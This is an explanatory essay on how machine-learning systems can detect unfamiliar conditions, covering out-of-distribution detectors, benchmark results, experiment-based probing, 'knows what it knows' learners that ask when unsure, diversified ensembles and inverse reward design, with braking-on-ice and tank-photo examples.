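A braking model trained on dry roads cannot predict the stopping distance on ice, but a warning that the road is unlike the model's training data would still let the driver slow down. Programs that give such warnings are called out-of-distribution detectors. Most work with an already trained network. They calculate a novelty score for each input and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs cause no alarm.

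### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. A network that tells cats from dogs outputs two probabilities that add up to 1. If the higher one is 0.55, the detector flags the image as suspicious, and if it is 0.99, the detector accepts it.

These probabilities compare cats only with dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the difference between its output and the other's. A ReLU network's outputs eventually change linearly as an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, so g can keep growing.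 If g grows from 2 to 10, confidence rises from 88% to 99.995%.

Distance detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it calculates in its internal layers. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares each feature's deviation with its normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance of an input from the centre of a class is

D² = Σ_i (f_i − m_i)² / σ_i²,

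where f_i is the input's value for feature i, m_i is the class average and σ_i is the standard deviation within a class. The novelty score is the D² of the nearest class.

Suppose a network that classifies road surfaces has two features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. Its dry-asphalt examples centre on (0, 0) and its gravel examples on (10, 0). If the features are normally distributed, about 95% of familiar inputs score below 6, so the system flags scores above 6. An input at (4, 0) has a D² of 16/4 = 4 from asphalt and 36/4 = 9 from gravel. Its score is the smaller value, 4, so the system accepts it. An input at (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16 and is flagged. It is closer to the asphalt centre in straight-line distance than the first input, but it scores higher because it deviates in the feature that varies less.

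Density detectors, which seem the most direct approach, train a separate model to estimate p(x), the probability density of the whole input, and raise an alarm when it is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The training images averaged 3.386 bits and the house numbers 2.389, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than the images it was trained on. Two other kinds of density model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

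One reason is that the point of highest density may not look like a typical example. Suppose each of 1,000 features independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input of all zeros then has the highest possible density. But it resembles no training example, because the squared distance between it and an example averages 1,000 and almost never falls below 800. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to how much the pixels vary in each set of images and to the model's curvature.

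### Current benchmark results

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher novelty score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the detectors.

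| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 81% | 58% | 73% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 81% | 84% | 95% | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers weighted using foreign images | 75% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| PRISM, their own distance method | 90% | 95% | 97% | 94% |

On endoscopy videos and on images of wheat, classifier confidence scored about 40%, which is worse than guessing. PRISM, which combines features from early and late layers and needs no foreign images, had the best overall average. But on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it missed about 36% of the foreign images when set to accept 95% of the normal ones.

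Foreign images that resemble the normal ones are harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its detector, which uses a model trained on both images and text, missed 61% of the images in one such collection at the same threshold.

The figures for detectors that learn from foreign examples can also be misleading, because the standard test uses new images from the same foreign collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested detectors on a collection that had not been used to fit them. For a simple detector that used all of a network's final features, AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The CIFAR-100 result was below the 80.8% of a distance score that used no foreign images. The detector had mostly learned to recognise one particular collection. A carmaker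 that fitted a detector to examples of snow and fog could make the same mistake by expecting it to work on spilled oil.

Test collections also have faults. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that a widely used set of supposedly very foreign images contains a copy of an ImageNet image, and that a detector's ranking in one image domain did not carry over to others. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes another fault, in which researchers label a class as foreign after including it in the data that define normal.

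Most of these benchmarks test detectors on new kinds of object. Ice on a road is different because the task and the possible answers stay the same, so a good benchmark score is only indirect evidence that a detector would notice it.

### How an omitted factor escapes detection

A new factor may leave no trace in the input. If a braking model receives only the speed, an icy stop from 20 m/s and a dry one have identical inputs, so every detector gives them the same score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why a cleverer score can't help. The best possible novelty score is the ratio

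p_new(x) / p_train(x),

which compares how likely the input is under new and old conditions. If drivers keep the same speeds on ice, the ratio is 1 for every input, and even this ideal score does no better than guessing. This is concept shift, which Tamang and colleagues note can occur without any change in P(x).

The factor may also reach the network but have little effect on its features. If weight decay has shrunk the weights on an input that never varied in training, a change in that input barely alters the features, so a detector that uses them will not flag it. The features may also fail to reflect a visible difference that the network did not need for its training task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

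Larger networks learn more features, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images, which gave it information that ordinary detectors don't have. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set of foreign images. Earlier layers sometimes keep information that later ones discard, which helps explain PRISM's results, but they can't recover an input that the first layer ignores.

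Finally, harmless variation in many features may hide a real change in one. Suppose ice shifts one feature by five standard deviations, while all the features keep their normal variation. With two features, a detector set to allow 5% false alarms catches more than 99% of icy roads. With 1,000 features, D² on a normal road averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45 either way. Ice adds only 25 on average, so at the same false-alarm rate the detector catches about 14% of icy roads.

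A detector that used only the relevant feature would avoid this problem, but its designer would have to know which feature was relevant. When Li and colleagues used foreign images to choose the most useful directions among the features, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

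Normal inputs can also look suspicious for reasons unrelated to novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores separated these photographs from a set of unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

### When is detection possible at all?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that receives only normal examples and must later tell them apart from foreign ones. If normal and foreign conditions can produce the same input, perfect detection is impossible. They prove that detection may be unlearnable even when the two never produce the same input. However many examples the learner has, they leave gaps, and without further assumptions it cannot tell whether an input in a gap is normal. For example,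 if a friction sensor gave readings of 0.61 and 0.62 in training, a reading of 0.615 could in principle be foreign.

The problem is solvable if every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. If the training readings cover friction from 0.5 to 0.8 and τ is 0.1, it accepts readings from 0.4 to 0.9 and flags ice at 0.1. It never misses a foreign input, and false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the normal range. If the designer also knows a limit on the size of that range, Garov and Chaudhuri show how to calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

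Detection is also learnable if the supports are separate and one of the two densities changes smoothly from point to point. Without such restrictions, a version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives further conditions that any learnable case must meet. These positive results require the new factor to show up in the input, so they don't help with an unrecorded one.

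### Detection by experiment

A system that can act may be able to reveal a hidden factor. A car braking gently at 0.5 m/s² slows equally well on dry asphalt and on ice. If the driver brakes for half a second, hard enough to decelerate at 3 m/s² on dry asphalt, the car loses 1.5 m/s there. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same braking takes off only about 0.5 m/s, because the tyres can slow the car at no more than about 1 m/s².

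In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) built an agent that finds such tests itself. Their motivating example is an autopilot that has learned to land in many crosswinds, but only with working engines. If an engine fails, the autopilot may interpret the aircraft's movements as the effect of a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might turn the nose from side to side and conclude from the weak response that an engine was damaged.

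The agent trains in simulated environments in which some causal factors vary and others stay fixed. It then enters a new environment and has to decide whether one of the fixed factors has changed. A new value of a factor that varied in training doesn't count. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It interacts with the new environment and finds the training environments that seem most similar. If it fails to lift a block, for example, it selects the environments with heavy blocks.
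2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide the selected environments and the new one into two clearly separate groups.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group by itself, the agent reports a new factor.

In the block example, another heavy block would respond to the actions much like the heavy blocks from training. A light block that only seems heavy because a motor is broken would respond differently to at least some of the actions.

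The main tests used a simulated three-fingered robot and a block. During training, either the mass or the size of the block varied. During testing, Sontakke and colleagues changed the damping of the robot's motors, which resists movement much as friction does, or the frequency of its sensor readings. They also changed the block's mass for agents that had trained only on different sizes. They repeated each combination of values ten times.

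The agent detected every change in sensor frequency. It detected changes in damping and mass more reliably the further the factor moved from its training value. It raised no false alarms in these tests. The ten runs in any single setting are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of 26% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time, but the result held across several settings. A comparison method did significantly worse. It trained ensembles of networks to predict each environment and measured how far their predictions differed.

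In a second simulator, the agent controlled running and hopping robots and had to detect changes in wind, gravity or the robot's mass. For two of the three robots, it often missed 20% increases or decreases in mass. Changes in gravity were the hardest to detect because the robots' masses had varied in training, so the agent had to separate the effects of gravity from those of mass. It did this by letting the robot fall, since falling bodies accelerate equally whatever their mass.

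Small changes are therefore the hardest to find with experiments too. That matters less if small changes do little harm, but a 20% change in mass may be enough to make a robot drop something.

### The cost and danger of probing

GalilAI needs copies of its training environments because it compares how they and the new environment respond to the same actions. It also has to try many action sequences. A simulator can reset the robot after each attempt, but an aircraft with a failed engine can't be reset.

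The search scores actions only by how well they separate the two groups, with no penalty for damage. To detect wind, one robot used its body as a sail and did front flips. To detect a change in mass, another did headstands, which avoided the effect of ground friction. These actions are good experiments in a simulator, but they would be alarming from a machine near people.

A test's safety can depend on the factor it is meant to reveal. Braking hard for half a second is harmless on a dry road, but on ice it may start a skid. A driver can reduce the danger by testing at low speed on a straight, empty road, before reaching a bend or a queue of traffic and urgently needing the answer. Testing is a bad idea when the worst plausible result is irreversible, or when carrying on cautiously without the answer would do less harm. An engineer could restrict the agent to a short list of approved tests,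 but it would then miss any factor that those tests do not reveal.

### New conditions and harmful ones

A camera-based novelty detector can give a driver the same warning whether or not a new road surface makes the predicted stopping distance wrong. Suppose a city repaves a street with red asphalt that has the same grip as black. The detector should raise an alarm because red roads are new to it, but the predicted stopping distance is still right. Ice also looks new, and on ice the prediction is 175 m too short.

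Paplhám and colleagues show that this follows from the definition of the task. The ideal novelty score depends only on how likely the input is under new and old conditions, not on how bad a wrong prediction would be. They compare it with regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. In the example, regret is zero on red asphalt and large on ice. When they tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, the methods ranked differently on novelty detection than on regret. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support.

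*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes experiments with tables of income and hospital-readmission data in which a difference in the inputs did not always make predictions worse. *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that data distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly.

A model is also more useful if it ignores harmless changes. Hospitals want a model that works on images from a new scanner, and designers build networks whose outputs change little when an image changes. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make it worse at handling such changes. In one test by Li and colleagues, this training reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

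To detect harmful changes, a system can instead monitor the model's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed tests that compare a model's recent errors with its earlier ones and raise an alarm only if the errors have grown by more than a chosen amount. Repeated checks normally make a false alarm more likely. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 99.4%. Their tests keep this overall chance within a limit the user chooses, however long the monitoring continues. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also lets the user set such a limit.

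Error monitoring can detect a factor even if it leaves no trace in the inputs. In the road example, the stops become longer than predicted. But someone has to measure the outcomes, and the factor is detected only after the first bad ones. As a compromise, *Failing Loudly* suggests finding the inputs that look most unlike the training data, having a person label them, and checking whether the model gets them wrong. An engineer would test the grip on the red street once and then turn off that alarm.

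### False alarms when the factor is rare

Suppose ice occurs on 1 drive in 1,000 and the detector checks one image per drive. Assume it performs as PRISM did on ImageNet, flagging 64% of foreign images and 5% of normal ones. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 drives.

| Road | Drives | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 100 | 64 |
| Not icy | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 64 of the 5,059 alarms, or 1.3%, are real. In general, if the factor occurs in a share r of cases, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

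rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Nearly 99 alarms in 100 are false, so drivers will probably start to ignore them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,560 while the detector still caught 64% of the ice. A stricter threshold would lower the false-alarm rate, but the detector would also catch less of the ice.

Engineers can control the false-alarm rate by ranking each new input's score against scores from normal inputs they set aside, as *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes. With 999 such scores, a detector that raises an alarm only when the new score is among the ten most unusual of the 1,000 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This limit holds as long as normal conditions stay the same, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any ice.

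Repeated readings help much more, because ice usually lasts longer than one image. Suppose the detector checks 20 images per drive and raises an alarm only if it flags at least eight of them. If its errors are independent, it catches about 99% of icy drives and gives a false alarm on about 3 normal drives in a million. In practice the errors are often not independent, because dirt on the camera or a street of red asphalt could affect all 20 images.

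## Can a learner find the questions its data leave open, and ask or hold back?

In a story that AI researchers have told since at least the early 1990s, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the photographs perfectly, even ones it did not see in training, but it fails on a new batch. Somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all the pictures of empty woods on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

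The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of it and finds no first-hand source. The versions differ on the decade, the country that made the tanks, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a system in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, but neither their paper nor Kanal's later account mentions a failure.

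The most likely origin is a comment that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made from the audience after a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. In an email reproduced in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, he says he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not mention anyone checking this.

The tank story still works as a thought experiment. A person who looked through the two piles of photographs might ask, before any training, whether the labels referred to tanks or to weather. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the task of getting a machine to do the same. The machine should recognise when its training data leave an answer open, and ask a person only when necessary. A novelty score might flag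 a photograph of a tank in sunshine as unusual, but it would not show that the labels have two possible meanings or that one more label would decide between them.

### Which differences are worth a question?

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. Ideally, the tank classifier would request a label for a picture of a tank in sunshine. But if it was already classifying by brightness, it might request labels for a series of plain grey images to find the exact brightness that separates "tank" from "no tank". A person would truthfully answer "no tank" every time and might never discover that the classifier was relying on brightness. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that active learning can produce "weird" questions of this kind, and suggests limiting the questions to realistic examples.

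Realistic questions can be useless too. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical, very capable system that learns what people value from labelled examples of happiness and suffering. The examples include no mechanical puppets that imitate happy people, so they leave open whether such puppets would be just as good, and the system ought to ask. But the examples also leave out many wind patterns and elevations, so the system might spend its first week asking about wind and its second about elevation. It would not ask whether the people need brains until "long after the programmers lost interest".

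The examples don't show that the question about brains matters more than the one about wind. To rank the two questions, the system needs some knowledge of what people care about, much as Corfield's readers need to know how digits work before they can dismiss a dark pixel in the corner. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, but leaves the problem open.

A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to different rules, can represent some of these doubts. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. A classifier with this variable would give an uncertain prediction for a tank in sunshine. It can't represent that doubt without the variable, so somebody must first think of light as a possible cue.

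### A learner that never guesses

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners that may not give wrong answers but may sometimes reply "I don't know". Each time they do, they receive the correct answer. The framework is called KWIK, after the paper's title. If the learner has a finite list of possible rules and the answers contain no errors, it can use a simple procedure:

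1. Keep every rule that fits all the labels so far.
2. Work out what each remaining rule predicts for the new input.
3. If they all agree, give that prediction.
4. If they disagree, reply "I don't know", learn the correct answer and delete every rule that got it wrong.

When rules disagree, at least one is wrong, so each "I don't know" removes at least one rule. Once only one rule is left, no disagreement is possible, so a learner that starts with N rules says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

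Suppose the tank classifier starts with four possible rules for labeling a photograph "tank": there is a tank, the sky is cloudy, both are true, or at least one is true. All four rules fit the training photographs, which are the first two rows of the table.

| Photograph | Tank | Cloudy | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No tank, sunny | No | No | No | No |
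| Tank, sunny | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No tank, cloudy | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The learner receives a photograph of a tank in sunshine. The rules predict different labels, so the learner outputs "I don't know", and a person labels the picture "tank". This eliminates "cloudy" and "both". The next picture shows empty woods under cloud, and the two remaining rules again predict different labels, so the learner outputs "I don't know" a second time. The label "no tank" eliminates "either" and leaves only the correct rule. The learner has needed two labels, one fewer than the maximum of three, and made no mistakes.

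The limit holds even if an opponent chooses the new photographs, because the proof doesn't assume that they resemble the old ones. Most guarantees in learning theory no longer apply when an omitted factor changes. For example, Taylor and colleagues discuss conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. That percentage depends on an assumption only slightly weaker than a fixed distribution. They also consider 95% too low for systems in which one error could be very harmful.

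A version of KWIK for weighted sums can handle the braking example. Suppose the stopping distance is

d = a·v² + b·s·v²,

where s is 0 on dry road and 1 on ice, and the learner doesn't know a or b. A dry stop from 20 m/s gives it the inputs (400, 0) and a distance of 29 m. A dry stop from 10 m/s has the inputs (100, 0), exactly a quarter of those, so the learner can predict about 7 m. An icy stop from 20 m/s has the inputs (400, 400), which are not a multiple of anything it has seen. It replies "I don't know" and learns that the answer is 204 m. It can then correctly predict 51 m for an icy stop from 10 m/s.

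Li and colleagues show that a learner with d unknown weights needs to ask at most d times if the answers are free of error. If ice and winter tyres had always occurred together in its data, the learner would ask about ice with summer tyres, because no combination of its earlier inputs would match that case.

### How many rules should be on the list?

A learner with a short list of possible rules needs to ask few questions, but someone has to justify leaving the other rules out. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who has to predict whether a given group of customers will fight. The owner assumes that one customer starts fights and another prevents them. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 questions. Without that assumption, the owner might have to ask about each of the 1,024 possible groups.

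If the list contains every possible rule, the learner can only memorise. In Ebtekar and colleagues' world of 19 whole numbers, it would know the answers for the three numbers it had observed and would have to ask about each of the other 16.

A learner that never guesses may have to say "I don't know" many times, even when the rule it is learning is fairly simple. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when certain conditions all hold, and the learner has to find out which of n possible conditions they are. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which never guesses, may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² times. With 40 possible conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" replies.

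### When the true rule is missing

The guarantee against mistakes holds only if the true rule is on the list. Suppose the tank classifier starts with only "cloudy", "both" and "either". It asks about a tank in sunshine, is told "tank", and is left with "either". It then labels every cloudy picture of empty woods as a tank, without asking again.

The procedure cannot reveal this error in a task with only two answers. Whenever the rules disagree, some give "yes" and others "no", so at least one is correct and stays on the list. With more possible answers, the correct one may match none of the rules. The list is then empty, which shows that the true rule was never on it. In a yes-or-no task, a person would also have to check some of the confident answers, including some for cloudy pictures of empty woods, to expose the error.

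The same thing happens if a learner assumes the stopping distance from a given speed is a straight-line function of friction. Two stops on roads with good grip determine the line, so the learner finds no open questions and confidently predicts far too short a distance on ice.

Neural networks make the problem harder because nobody can list all the functions a network might learn. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple kinds of rule. A later version of KWIK doesn't assume that the true rule is among the candidates, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for linear rules. A more practical approach is to train several networks and use them as a small sample of the rules that fit the data.

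### Why ordinary ensembles agree

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data, usually with different random seeds. Engineers often treat disagreement between its members as a sign of uncertainty. This works only if the members have learned different rules. If every member of a tank-detecting ensemble has learned to treat clouds as the sign of a tank, they will all miss a tank in sunshine, and no disagreement will reveal the error.

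Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested this with images made of four smaller pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and an object such as a car. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. They then tested each one separately by making the other three random. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group on each test, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 50%.

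| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 trained to differ | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained with only that cue informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit, so their agreement was no evidence that the digit was the right cue. The last row shows that the network could use the other pictures when it had to.

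### Training models to disagree

Teney and colleagues made the models differ by adding a penalty to the training error. For each training image, they calculated how strongly each model's output would respond to small changes in its inputs. These responses form a list of numbers called the input gradient. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is proportional to

g₁ · g₂,

the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Suppose there are only two inputs, the presence of a tank and the brightness of the sky. If both models respond only to brightness, their gradients are (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the product is 1. If one responds only to the tank, its gradient is (1, 0) and the product falls to 0. The models can then reduce the penalty by using different cues while still fitting the labels.

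The gain was small on more natural photographs. The models had to recognise activities such as climbing in test pictures set in unfamiliar places, for example on ice instead of rock. The best of 64 models scored 67.1%, compared with 64.9% for the best of 64 ordinary ones. The researchers picked the best model in each group using the test results, which a user could not do. They emphasise that choosing a model requires information from outside the training data.

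DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), uses some of that information earlier. It needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions as well as the labelled training data. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads. All the heads must fit the training labels, but their predictions on the unlabelled examples should be statistically independent.

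It is better to make the heads' predictions independent than to make them disagree as often as possible. If one head predicts "tank" exactly when the other predicts "no tank", they always disagree, but both may be using the clouds. DivDis therefore minimises mutual information, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. When the two answers are equally common, mutual information is 1 bit if the heads always agree or always disagree, and 0 if their predictions are independent.

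A person then labels the examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. The main tests used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, the training pictures always showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background.

| Method, with two models or heads | Accuracy |
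|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble because neither of its two models had learned a good rule. The gradient penalty result is less informative, because Teney and colleagues used between 8 and 96 models and generally found more cues when they used more.

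A person can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. In another test, each image combined a digit with a picture of a car or truck. Maps of the regions that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could choose the right head by looking at the maps for a single training image.

### What the new examples must contain

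DivDis needs inputs from the new conditions, but not the correct answers for them. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A hospital could collect X-rays of untreated patients, train the heads to make different predictions on them, and ask a doctor to label a few. A carmaker with no records from icy roads lacks the inputs to do the same.

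The mix of unlabelled examples also matters. Suppose half of the unlabelled photographs contain tanks and half are cloudy, but 90% show either tanks under clouds or empty woods in sunshine. The rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" agree on that 90%, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. DivDis would penalise this pair, although it is the pair a user would want to find. It might instead select two less accurate rules that happen to be independent.

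Later studies report related problems. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* tested DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* that trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on out-of-distribution data. It found such methods highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) object that an existing approach of this kind needs a lot of computation and someone to supply the out-of-distribution examples.

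In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a set of concepts that fit the labels but differ on only some of the new inputs. This approach seems better suited to cases when tanks and clouds still usually occur together. ACE matched or beat earlier methods on tests in which the misleading cue and the label always coincided in training.

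### Extending a concept, or refusing to

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, has proposed a broader approach called concept extrapolation. A system would generate several ways to extend a concept beyond its training examples, and then it or a person would choose among them. In CoinRun, the candidates would include "get the coin" and "go to the right", and one level with the coin elsewhere would be enough to choose between them.

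A person's answer can only select among the candidates, so if every candidate relies on the position of the wall, the person can't select one that relies on the coin. In a toy problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues found that 20 linear heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the data. An image classifier has far more possible rules, and there is no comparable way to check that its heads cover them.

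If nobody is available to choose, the system can limit its use of the concept to cases where the candidates agree. Taylor and colleagues use the term "conservative concepts" for useful concepts that exclude very unusual examples and edge cases. A conservative concept of a tank might be the rule "both" from the table, which accepts only tanks under cloud. It would never mistake cloudy woods for a tank, but it would miss every tank in sunshine. The rule would therefore suit a system that chooses targets, but not one that warns soldiers about an approaching enemy.

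### A robot that meets lava

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this kind of caution to goals, in a method called inverse reward design. In their main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer does not think about lava because the training world contains none, but the robot later encounters some.

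A robot that follows the written function literally treats lava as worth 0, since the function gives it no value. Inverse reward design instead treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the world the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward, training world) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training world) × P(true reward).

In a world without lava, the designer would have written the same function whether lava was harmless or disastrous. That function is therefore equally likely for every value lava could have, so the robot keeps its initial probabilities for that value, just as the dry-road records left the odds on c unchanged.

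Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to values of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing the lava, and apart from that value, crossing scores 2 points more than going round. The robot could also ask the designer first, which lowers its score by 1, and then take the better route.

| Value of lava | Cross | Go round | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| +10 | +12 | 0 | +11 |
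| Average | +2 | 0 | +3.67 |
| Worst case | −8 | 0 | −1 |

If the robot can't ask, crossing the lava has the best average outcome. The possibilities of +10 and −10 cancel out, so the average value of lava is 0. This is the same value as under the literal reading, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't change its behaviour. If the robot considered only −10 and 0, with equal probability, crossing would average −3 and the robot would go round.

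A robot that compares the worst possible outcomes goes around in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of cautious planning to keep their robot away from lava.

If asking is allowed, the robot that maximises the average asks when the penalty for asking is less than about 2.67. The worst-case robot never asks if there is any penalty. In the worst case the lava is harmful, and the robot has taken a penalty of 1 to learn that it should go round, which it was going to do anyway. One remedy is to exclude any option that could lose more than a fixed amount, say 2, and then choose the option with the best average from the rest, which would lead the robot to ask.

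### The price of caution

A robot loses little by going around the lava in the example, but it may meet many unfamiliar things, most of them harmless. Suppose that 1 in 100 is harmful, and that the robot loses 10 points for each harmful thing it doesn't avoid and 2 points for each detour. Over 1,000 encounters, it would lose 2,000 points by avoiding everything and about 100 by avoiding nothing. If it lost 1,000 points for each harmful thing instead, avoiding nothing would lose it about 10,000, so the detours would be well worth making. The break-even point is a loss of 200 points per harmful thing. A robot that plans for the worst case would take the detour every time, because it ignores how rare the harm is.

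A learner that holds back also needs an option known to be safe. The robot in the example can go round, but a car that meets an unfamiliar surface in traffic may have no safe option, because it could skid if it carries on and be hit from behind if it stops. Waiting for a person to answer can also cause trouble, as it did in the San Francisco power cut.

Questions take up people's time, but one answer can serve for many decisions. Once the designer has said that lava is harmful, the robot need not ask at the next crossing, and neither need any other robot that receives the answer. The burden grows when the answers are uncertain. If experts looking at blurred photographs of the same kind say "tank" only some of the time, the learner has to estimate a probability instead of recording a single answer. For this case, Li and colleagues give a sufficient number of replies of "I don't know":

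(1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ),

where ε is the error the learner may make in the probability and δ is the chance that it exceeds that error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 738 answers about that one kind of photograph. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, 185 are enough.

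## Do more varied data, or causal models, prevent the failure?

A model needs to make fewer queries if fewer conditions are new to it. Developers can try to reduce the need for queries before deployment by varying more factors in the training data or by training the model to rely on causes rather than things that merely accompany them.

### Randomising a simulator

Many robots learn in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. But a programmer chose the simulator's textures and lighting, so a network trained on its images may fail on images from a real camera. Domain randomisation changes such details at random from one training image to the next. The idea is that with enough variety in the simulator, real images may fall within the range the network has learned to handle. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network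 to locate objects using only simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick them up from a cluttered scene.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the method as minimising the average error

E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x, e), y)].

Here x stands for what matters to the answer, such as an object's position, and e for what doesn't, such as its texture. The simulator combines them into an image o(x, e), y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the network's error. If y does not depend on e, the network does best by ignoring e.

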